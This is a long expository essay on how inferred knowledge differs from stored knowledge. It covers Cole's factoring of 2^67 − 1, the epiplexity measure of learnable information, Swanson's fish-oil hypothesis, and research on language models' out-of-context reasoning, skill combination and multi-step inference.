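In the nineteenth century, Édouard Lucas devised a method for testing whether a number of the form 2^n − 1 is prime without finding its factors. Cole (1903) reports in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* that Lucas announced that his calculations indicated that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 both had smaller factors. He was right about the first but wrong about the second, which is prime, even though both answers followed from arithmetic that every mathematician accepted.

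Frank Cole, a professor at Columbia University, looked for the factors of 2^67 − 1. He began with a table of its quadratic remainders, the remainders that perfect squares leave when divided by it. A quadratic remainder of a number is also one for each of its factors, so each entry rules out about half of the candidates, and 24 entries reduce sixteen million candidates to one or two. Cole also worked out that every factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 when divided by 1,608. He searched the first sixteen million numbers this way and found no factors.

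He then looked for two squares whose difference was 2^67 − 1, because x² − y² equals (x − y)(x + y). His table narrowed x down to a few series of numbers, including 1,323,536,760k + 1,160,932,384. Further tests on k left the value 287, which gave

381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783² = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

According to a story told by the mathematician E. T. Bell, Cole said the work had taken him "three years of Sundays". MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole* notes that a computer now finds the factors in a few seconds.

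For an ideal reader who knows the number, these factors have a probability of one, and −log₂ 1 is zero, so they carry no information. Another reader might know the number and Cole's rule about division by 1,608 but have no time to test anything. The smaller factor must be below the number's square root, and about 15 million candidates in that range satisfy the rule. If this reader treats them all as equally likely, learning the smaller factor provides log₂(15,000,000), or about 24, bits of information.

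The factors are also useful because they are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can multiply them by hand in a few minutes, without trusting the person or program that found them.

### Epiplexity: information for a reader with limited computation

In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues proposed a theory of information for readers with limited computing time in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The paper starts from three results of classical information theory that seem to conflict with experience.

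In classical information theory, a deterministic process cannot add information. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, ended up with megabytes of weights and superhuman skill. Yet the theory implies that it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions.

In information theory, the total information in two pieces of data does not depend on which comes first. But a reader who can easily compute the product of two large primes may be unable to work out the primes from the product. Language models also predict English text better from left to right than from right to left.

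The third is that a model trained to predict data can at best match the process that generated the data. This suggests that the model need not learn anything the process did not use. Finzi and colleagues answer with an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A murder mystery names the murderer near the end. To predict the name, a model has to work it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards.

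To resolve these conflicts, Finzi and colleagues split the information in data into a part that a limited reader can learn and a part that looks random to that reader. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T. Using such a program, one can describe the data in two parts: the program itself, which takes |P| bits, and the details it fails to predict, which take log₂ 1/P(X) bits on average. Let P* be the program that makes the total

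|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

as small as possible, where E stands for the average over possible data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity". The second part is the time-bounded entropy.

A record of a thousand fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity. The best program gives heads and tails equal probability, which leaves all thousand bits unpredictable. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails has little epiplexity and little unpredictable content, because a tiny program predicts all of it. Data have high epiplexity when a long program predicts enough that a shorter one would miss to justify its extra length.

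Random number generators show why the time limit matters. A secure generator could turn a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. An ideal reader could try every seed, so the output contains at most 256 bits of classical information. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any reader limited to a practical amount of computation, such output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, here close to a million bits, and almost no epiplexity. A deterministic program has therefore created a great deal of information for this reader, but almost none of it is structure the reader could learn.

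### Estimating epiplexity from training

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. Their simpler method needs only the loss curve, the record of how badly a network predicts each new batch of data before it trains on that batch. They subtract the final loss from every earlier one and add up the differences:

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)],

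where Zᵢ is the batch at step i, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_M is the finished network. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

Suppose the losses on five batches are 10, 7, 5, 4 and 4 bits. The differences from the final loss are 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to an estimate of 10 bits. If the network learns everything from the first batch, the losses might be 10, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the estimate is 6 bits. On random data the loss stays at 10 and the estimate is zero.

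Finzi and colleagues describe this method as a heuristic. They also developed a slower, more rigorous method in which one network learns from the outputs of another. The heuristic's estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in a similar order.

One set of experiments used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing zeros and ones, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules. The researchers trained networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would be after 48 steps, and estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of results.

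| Rule | What happens to the row | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the pattern shifts sideways | low | low |
| 30 | the pattern becomes scrambled | very high | almost none |
| 54 | moving shapes form and collide | medium | high |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row is the original shifted 48 places. The network learned this quickly. It made no progress on rule 30, but on rule 54 it kept improving as training continued. The three programs that generated the data are equally short and run for equally long, so a program's length and running time don't determine how much there is to learn from its output.

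Another experiment tested the idea behind the murder mystery. The researchers applied rule 30 for four steps to a row of 32 cells and trained a network to predict the result with up to five of the original cells hidden. Hiding h cells leaves 2^h possible originals, and the network's loss fell to h bits, the lowest value possible. The training this took grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the network learned to try every candidate and discard those that did not fit. The process that generated the data only ran the rule forwards and deleted some cells, but the network had to learn how to infer the missing cells, and the estimated epiplexity rose as more were hidden.

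This is good evidence that a system trained only to predict can acquire a procedure that the source of its data never used, but it comes from small networks on an artificial task. The mathematical results are also modest so far. Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that epiplexity can grow without limit, but they can guarantee only logarithmic growth in the size of the data. They estimate much faster growth for text and images.

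Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular new task, because it measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is relevant. They trained models on chess games written either in the usual order or with the final position before the moves. The second order had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were better at judging which side was ahead but no better at solving chess puzzles. Epiplexity also describes a body of data for a given kind of learner, so it cannot show whether a single output is new.

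### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Many useful inferences from published facts are not deductions. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a medical hypothesis that he had put together from other people's articles. He called this kind of knowledge "undiscovered public knowledge", because each piece was in print but nobody had connected them.

The hypothesis concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold and cut off circulation. *EpiphaNet*, an article about a tool for finding such connections, describes how Swanson reached it. Reports on Raynaud's patients mentioned that their blood was unusually viscous and their red cells were less able to change shape, which they need to do to pass through narrow vessels. Swanson then searched for work on these blood properties that did not mention Raynaud's,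 and found that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds a third link, the tendency of platelets to clump together, which was high in the patients and which fish oil reduced.

In a paper the following year, Swanson compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. A researcher who followed the citations in either group would not have reached the other. The two groups are connected in the same way as the railway documents, with changes in the blood in place of station B. Researchers have since tested whether language models can join facts from separate documents in this way.

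The hypothesis that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's was new to the published literature, according to *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989). The separate findings behind it were all old, including that these patients have viscous blood and that fish oil makes blood less viscous.

Unlike the five-hour journey or Cole's factors, that claim did not follow from the published findings. Viscous blood might be a result of Raynaud's rather than a cause, or fish oil's effect might be too small to matter. An ideal reader of both literatures could have worked out how likely the hypothesis was, but would still have needed a trial to find out whether it was true.

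*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports such a trial. The researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who was taking which. They then cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease, five of the 11 who took fish oil had no attack at one of the later tests, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

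Swanson presented the trial as support for his view that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. The trial is encouraging evidence for the medical hypothesis, but the groups were small and the statistical support was borderline. It is weaker evidence for the method, because one successful prediction doesn't show how many similar predictions would fail.

*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* reports that Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay used statistical tools to find Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's again in 1996. But they knew what they were looking for. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports a 2004 test that ranked everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th, and 1,512th under a second scoring method. A program that joined facts mechanically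 would therefore have produced more than a thousand other suggestions before Swanson's, and someone would still have had to decide which of them deserved a trial.

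## Inferring facts that no training document states

Swanson could reread the articles when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. A language model usually answers without seeing its training documents again, so it can use only what training left of them in its weights. Researchers call inference of this kind out-of-context reasoning. The context is the text the model can read as it answers, namely the prompt and its own output so far. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, reserves the term for cases in which the reasoning steps are also missing from the context, so the model must answer at once.

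Out-of-context reasoning is the cleanest way to test whether a model inferred a fact or retrieved it, because an experimenter can write the documents. The answer to an ordinary question may be in a private corpus, or in a paraphrase that a search would miss. To avoid this problem, the experimenter fine-tunes a finished model (trains it further) on a small set of texts about something invented. Together, the texts imply a fact that none of them states. If the model then gives that fact much more often than chance, it cannot have copied it.

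### An unnamed city, a biased coin and a hidden function

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment of this kind. Developers sometimes remove dangerous text from training data, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model could work out the missing facts from hints in what remained. They tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data that hinted at harmless facts. The table shows the five tasks, with results for GPT-3.5.

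| Task | Example of a training document | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | City 50337 is Paris | named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | CoinA landed heads | CoinA lands heads 70% of the time | low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models leaned the right way between 70% and 80% |
| Functions | f(19) = 6 | f divides by 3 and rounds down | defined most of the simple functions |
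| Mixture of functions | −26 gives −78, −96 gives −288, 93 gives 279 | the two functions in use are x − 1 and 3x | poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | gave the right values 80% probability on average |

For the Locations task, the researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random numbers. About 5,000 fine-tuning documents per city gave its distance or direction from known places, all at least 2,000 km away so that no nearby place would reveal the answer. A single distance, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, places the city somewhere on a circle. A second distance leaves at most two points, and a third usually leaves one. The models also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, although none of the documents mentioned food. They estimated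 distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km but did worse on cities close to the hidden one.

The coin task requires a model to combine many documents, because a single toss is weak evidence. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time is about 1.14 times (0.8/0.7) as likely to land heads as a 70% coin, while the 70% coin is 1.5 times (0.3/0.2) as likely to land tails. Over 100 tosses with 80 heads, these ratios multiply to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the 80% coin. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses.

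In the Functions task, the models learned 19 functions with meaningless names from pairs of inputs and outputs. They could often write a correct Python definition, even for functions such as x + 883, which are unlikely to appear often in ordinary text. They had more trouble with functions that both multiply and add. They were also weak at combining functions, beating the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one function to the result of another.

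The baseline accounts for lucky guesses. A model asked to define an unknown function might answer "x + 14" fairly often whatever it had trained on, so the researchers also asked about the other functions and counted how often it gave that answer. A model that picked at random among the 19 definitions would be right one time in 19.

The researchers also put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, without letting it write out its reasoning. It essentially failed on the locations, coins and parity tasks. This suggests that the fine-tuned models worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling the documents and reasoning about them when asked. The comparison is rough because fine-tuning used many more documents and the researchers did not try to get the best performance from prompting.

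GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. But the training documents were all about the hidden facts, whereas in an ordinary corpus the hints are scattered among millions of irrelevant pages. Treutlein and colleagues also thought that 2024 models were unlikely to be capable of the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

### From behaviour to a name, and from a habit to a character

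Swanson's hypothesis was an inference to the best explanation. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can make such inferences from facts learned in training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The descriptions included no examples of this behaviour. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier answers were in the style of one chatbot, and asked for its name.

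After German answers, GPT-4o often identified itself as Pangolin. It mostly failed to name the other two, and answers full of vowels made it less likely to choose Axolotl than it was with no examples. It was better at describing the behaviour, but it could do that from the conversation alone. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models step by step to use more words beginning with vowels. A model that had already read the description of Axolotl learned to do this more readily than one that had not. One success in three is weak evidence of a general ability, although Pangolin's behaviour may have been the easiest to recognise.

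Other experiments train a model on a narrow habit and test whether its behavior changes more broadly. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained only to make risky choices went on to call themselves risk-takers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give nineteenth-century bird names and then behaved as if it were living in that century, though no training document gave the date. But the model may not have reasoned from the names to a date, since training could instead have strengthened everything it associates with old books.

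*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that association can account for both good and bad inferences. Suppose a model learns that several people who live in Paris speak French, and then that Raoul lives in Paris. It can reasonably conclude that Raoul speaks French. But if the same people also happened to own parrots, the same process would lead it to conclude that Raoul owns a parrot. The five language models in the study readily learned such links from few examples, whether or not the facts were related. Inferring a fact that no document states therefore doesn't show that a model distinguishes good reasons from coincidences.

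### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models often could not reverse a fact they had learned in one direction, a failure they called the reversal curse. Owain Evans used the best-known example in a talk that year, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*. A model would name Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked for Tom Cruise's mother, but it could fail when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The same models had no such difficulty when the fact was in the prompt.

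The two sentences are equivalent, so a system that stored the fact as a relation between two people should manage both. Next-token training gives a reason for the difference, because a document that names Tom Cruise before his mother trains the model to produce her name after his, but not his name after hers. A model may therefore fail to retrieve a fact that is in its corpus when the prompt gives one name rather than the other.

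After training only on examples that gave a function's input before its output, the models in *Connecting the Dots* could still work out an input from an output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models identified a simple function and then applied what they already knew about inverting functions. This cannot work for names, because no rule leads from a mother's name to her son's.

### Two steps without writing anything down

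To answer a question such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?", a model has to recall that she was born in 1989 and then that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. If the model is allowed to write before answering, it can write "1989" and then only has to recall who won that year. If it has to answer at once, one part of the network has to pass the year to another without the year appearing in text.

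A model can answer a multi-step question correctly by a shortcut if a training document mentions both the question's starting point and its answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested for this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) by leaving out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models answered about 80% of the remaining questions correctly when the intermediate step was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. They did much better when they could write out their reasoning.

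*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts to exclude shortcuts. Models such as GPT-4o failed to combine two facts learned separately in fine-tuning unless they wrote out the steps. Their success when they did so showed that they had learned both facts. They could also combine facts without writing out the steps when one was invented and the other was familiar from pretraining. The food questions about City 50337 fit this pattern, because the model had to combine the city's newly learned identity with what it already knew about French cooking.

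A transformer may fail to combine two facts it has learned because it passes information through its layers in a fixed order. If it retrieves the first fact in a late layer, the layers that hold the second may already have run. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models correctly retrieved the bridge, the entity that links the two facts, but later layers often did not use it. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues found that small models could learn to take several reasoning steps without writing them out, but the number of layers they needed grew linearly with the number of steps, and the amount of training data grew exponentially.

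Models struggle to infer unstated facts even when the prompt contains all the information they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three gave pairs of people born in the same year, and the last was a question about one person's birth year. Guessing among the three years would score 33%. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored at most about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their lead over guessing.

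Another approach, the looped transformer, sends information through the same layers more than once. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that small models, looped or not, answered almost no two-step questions if the bridge had never appeared in a two-step training example. They then built models that turn the bridge into the embedding of a word before the second pass, much as if the model had written it down. Two of the three versions answered nearly perfectly when trained only on answers. When training covered every token, as it does for ordinary language models, their accuracy rose and then fell, even though they still recalled both facts.

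These small models are poor guides to the strongest current systems. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) measured how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. The figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019 and was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough range of 8 minutes to an hour. Astra also answered every question in a test of chained look-ups with up to ten steps, while GPT-5.5 answered 63%. Sebastian Raschka has discussed reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which he described as rumours.

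Astra's results show that a current model can take many steps without writing them down. But the tests did not plant facts in its training data, so they don't show how well it would combine two facts that each appeared in only one training document. Strong models can easily answer such two-step questions when they write out their reasoning, if they can recall each fact.

### Judging an answer by the process behind it

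Outside such experiments, it is hard to establish that an answer is absent from the corpus. Under an alternative criterion, an answer is an inference if the model derived it from other facts, even if the corpus also states it. Adding the two legs of the train journey is then an inference even if the old timetable is in the corpus. Guessing a common journey time is not an inference, even if no document gives the figure and the answer is therefore new.

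GPT-3.5 may have inferred during fine-tuning that City 50337 was Paris and only retrieved that result when asked. Answering the question would then be retrieval, but the fact itself would still be the product of an inference, because no training document stated it. Similarly, a person can remember the solution to a puzzle they solved last year.

Researchers can sometimes observe an intermediate step of an inference inside the network. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built a substitute network with more interpretable parts and traced how those parts affected one another. They found activity representing Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they replaced this activity in the original model with activity representing California,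 the answer changed to "Sacramento".

Swapping the states is stronger evidence than finding activity for Texas, because that activity might have accompanied the answer without affecting it. But the researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model combined a two-step inference with an association. Their method explained the model's behavior satisfactorily for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations describe a simplified substitute for the model. The method also does not show which documents taught the model either step. The order of the steps may vary too. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that models work through them in successive layers in the order the question requires.

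### Which documents an answer depends on

Influence functions approach the process from the training data. The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer's probability changed. Since this costs far too much, researchers estimate what would happen if the document counted slightly more in training. In simplified form, the influence of document x is

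influence(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x),

where f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, L(x) is the model's loss on the document and, as in Domingos's formula, ∇ lists how each quantity responds to the weights. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves as the weights move, and so how strongly the other documents resist a change. A positive score means that the document made the answer more probable.

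Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain. They also used 40 questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations, which the model answered with written steps. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

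For the larger model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 30% of the factual questions and to none of the mathematical ones. For the smaller model, the figures were 55% and 7%. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Many of the documents that influenced the slope calculations explained the procedure, either in code or with the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). At least one such document was among the 100 most influential for each of the 20 slope questions with the larger model, and for 16 of the 20 with the smaller.

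One would expect this pattern if the models had learned a method and applied it to new numbers. Similar wording does not seem to explain it, because questions that looked alike but required no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents. Ruis and colleagues also checked the influence scores in a separate fine-tuning experiment. Removing high-scoring documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of randomly chosen documents.

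The main weakness is that 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, are a small sample of the corpus. Documents that contain the exact answers might be rare and missing from the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for sums with small numbers, and for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found the results of individual steps in sampled documents that had not ranked among the most influential. The estimates also leave out the later fine-tuning and parts of the network. Even a perfect ranking would identify the documents the model learned from but not what they taught it. A document that explains slopes could teach it to calculate them or only to lay out a solution in the usual way.

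### When a model has both calculated and memorised the answer

The 13 arithmetic questions come close to a difficult case for the process criterion. The models apparently calculated results that were already in the corpus, although nobody showed that the models had memorised them. Suppose a model has memorised the five-hour figure from the timetable and also adds two and three. Each process contributes 3 points to the score for "five", and the model gives that answer if the score is above 2. Disabling either process lowers the score from 6 to 3, so the answer stays the same. An experimenter who disabled them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered.

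The criterion assumes that one process produced the answer, but here two did, and each was sufficient. It is more reasonable to say that the model both inferred and remembered the figure, just as a person can know that 7 × 8 is 56 and work it out anyway. If sufficient memory ruled out inference, then a model that learned the timetable would no longer be inferring the figure, even though its calculation had not changed. If neither process were sufficient alone, as may happen when an association only strengthens a two-step inference, the answer would be partly inferred.

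The network that learned clock addition was in this position for part of its training, when its answers to the memorised cells could not show how far it had learned to add. A useful test needs a question for which recall and inference would produce different answers, such as the railway question with changed journey times.

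## Combining known skills into a new ability

The experiments on unstated facts tested whether models can join pieces of information. A similar question arises about skills, which are procedures that a model can apply to new material. A model that can read timetables and add journey times may still fail to plan a trip with five changes. If a model does combine skills it already has, some people may say the result is nothing new because every component was already there, while others may call it a new ability because the model can now do something it could not do before.

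### More combinations than a corpus can hold

Suppose there are 1,000 skills, such as using a metaphor or applying a general rule to a case, and a task requires five of them. The number of possible sets is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8 × 10^12.

With 100 topics to write about, there are about 8 × 10^14 combinations of five skills and a topic. RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has about 5 × 10^10 sentences. Even if every sentence began a passage with a different combination, the collection would cover only about one combination in 16,500. Some passages show more than five skills, but even if every passage showed ten, and so contained 252 different sets of five, the collection would still cover less than 2% of the combinations.

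A model that succeeds on a tenth of these combinations must succeed on many that it never saw in training. Arora and Goyal (2023) made this argument in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* and gave a reason to expect such success. In their theory, understanding a piece of text takes a random set of skills, and multiple-choice questions test that understanding. Part of a model's prediction loss comes from the unpredictability of language, and the rest comes from the model's misunderstandings. In past experiments, the loss from misunderstandings roughly halved when developers made both the model and its corpus ten times larger.

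Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and a tenfold increase in scale cuts this to 5%. If we join the texts two at a time, the larger model makes mistakes on at most 10% of the joined texts. Each joined text requires twice as many skills, which we can treat as random pairs. The larger model therefore handles pairs of skills as well as the smaller one handled single skills. Another tenfold increase in scale gives the same result for sets of four.

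This conclusion assumes that skills mix at random and that the trend in prediction loss continues. Arora and Goyal count a model as competent at a combination of skills if it correctly answers questions about texts that require that combination, so their conclusion does not establish what happens inside the network when it combines skills. Their measure also does not cover out-of-distribution texts.

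### The Skill-Mix test

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the counting argument into a test. They drew skills at random from a list of 101 and a topic from a list of 100, then asked a chatbot to illustrate all the skills in a few sentences on that topic. GPT-4 had to write about duelling using four skills, including metaphor and everyday physics. It called the fight "this dance with steel" and described victory as "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". When the researchers tried some four-skill tasks themselves, they averaged more than seven minutes on each.

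The table shows how often at least one of three attempts received full marks. GPT-4 graded the attempts, and the researchers checked samples of its grading. In the strict version, they dropped 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the passage named it.

| Skills to combine | GPT-4 | GPT-4, strict version | GPT-3.5, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 4% |
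| 4 | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0% |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | not tested |

Counting alone cannot show that GPT-4's successes were new, because the lists were short. The 84 skills in the strict version give about 31 million sets of five, or 3 billion combinations with the topics, and RedPajama has more sentences than that. So Yu and colleagues also estimated how rare the skills and topics are. On average, each skill occurs in at most 1.44% of passages and each topic in at most 0.22%. If they occur independently, the expected number of passages with a particular combination of five skills and a topic is at most

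0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × (5 × 10^10) ≈ 0.07.

The corpus therefore contains at most about 7% of the combinations. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, more than a third of its successes were on combinations absent from it. With six skills, the corpus contains at most 0.1% of the combinations and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all its successes were on new combinations.

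The researchers could check the assumption of independence only for pairs of skills. If combinations of five skills were twice as common as estimated, the corpus could contain all of GPT-4's successes. Combinations of six would have to be about 80 times as common as estimated, so the result for six skills is much more secure. The estimates are also uncertain because GPT-4's own corpus is private and may be larger than RedPajama.

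Skill-Mix is good evidence that a model in 2023 could produce combinations of skills it had not seen in its training text. But a writer can often combine skills such as metaphor and syllogism without either affecting the other much. Models of the same period did much worse at arithmetic and planning, where each step depends on the result of the one before.

### When each step depends on the last

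*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones, even after training on examples with every step written out. Training for much longer, at a cost of $50,000 for one run, made no difference.

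Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of each problem to calculations they had seen. When a model answered correctly, more of the problem's partial calculations had appeared in full in its training data than when it answered wrongly. The models also learned shortcuts, such as finding the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers. For example, 347 × 29 ends in 3 because 7 × 9 is 63, so a model can get that digit right without doing the rest of the multiplication. In one test, 82% of the correct final answers followed written work that contained at least one error, which is good evidence that the written steps did not fully determine those answers. However, the link between correct answers and the training data is only a correlation, and the researchers could not look inside the models.

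They also gave a mathematical argument that long chains of steps are likely to fail. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. A more general version allows a probability c that a model with a wrong intermediate result returns to the right one at the next step. As the chain grows, the upper limit on the chance of a correct result approaches

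c / (c + ε).

With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the limit is about 1%. Dziri and colleagues expected c to be tiny, because a model that continues from a wrong number will usually reach the right one only by luck. But a model that checks its work can find the mistake and go back. If it recovers with probability c = 0.2, the limit is 95%. The argument therefore applies mainly to a process that cannot correct itself, and it does not rule out reducing ε through further training.

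In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models applied two operations to strings of letters and wrote out the intermediate result. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA.

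Two operations, replacing the letters of a word and moving its first letter to the end, can be combined into four two-step sequences if an operation can be repeated. Models trained on three of these sequences answered new examples of those three perfectly. On the fourth, moving the first letter twice, they gave a fully correct response 0.01% of the time. They usually wrote the intermediate step correctly and then gave the wrong answer. In another experiment, models that had learned to replace the letters and then move the first one had to do the same operations in reverse order. They always gave the right answer but wrote the wrong intermediate step. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so a model could reach the right answer using the order it already knew.

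Small changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters could not handle three or five, and often added or removed letters to get back to four. Inserting a single meaningless token into the question lowered accuracy. But adding examples of the missing combination, equal to about 0.015% of the data, was enough for models to learn it quickly.

### Larger and newer models

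Critics of such experiments often object that we can learn little about leading systems from models this small. Zhao and colleagues anticipated this by training models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights and fine-tuning existing models with 8 billion and 14 billion, all of which showed the same pattern. That answers the objection for models of those sizes, but the range of combinations in the data may matter more than size. A model that learns only three combinations can treat each one as a separate operation. An ordinary corpus contains far too many combinations for this, so a model that learns a general way to combine operations can predict the text much better.

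Later AI systems have provided stronger evidence against a fixed limit by producing long computer-checked proofs, in which every step has to be correct. They can write out steps, test them and discard the ones that fail, which is the kind of recovery that Dziri and colleagues' argument assumed to be rare. The fine-tuned GPT-3's failure at long multiplication reflected that model and its training, and did not show that language models can never chain many steps.

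Newer models still make simple mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Some drop is inevitable, since four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only 89% of the time.

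Kelly and colleagues meant each question to test a single basic ability. They classed one question, which asked for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, as a test of identifying colours. But answering it also requires reading the sign and counting letters, so whether it tests one skill or a combination depends on how finely we divide skills. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence about chaining steps in text. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had failed. The best models could solve nearly all of them at least some of the time, but not consistently.

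### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Much of the progress since 2023 came from a form of posttraining called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model tries to solve a problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution or, for code, runs a set of tests. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, so it has to learn from solutions it happens to produce.

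Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

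1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

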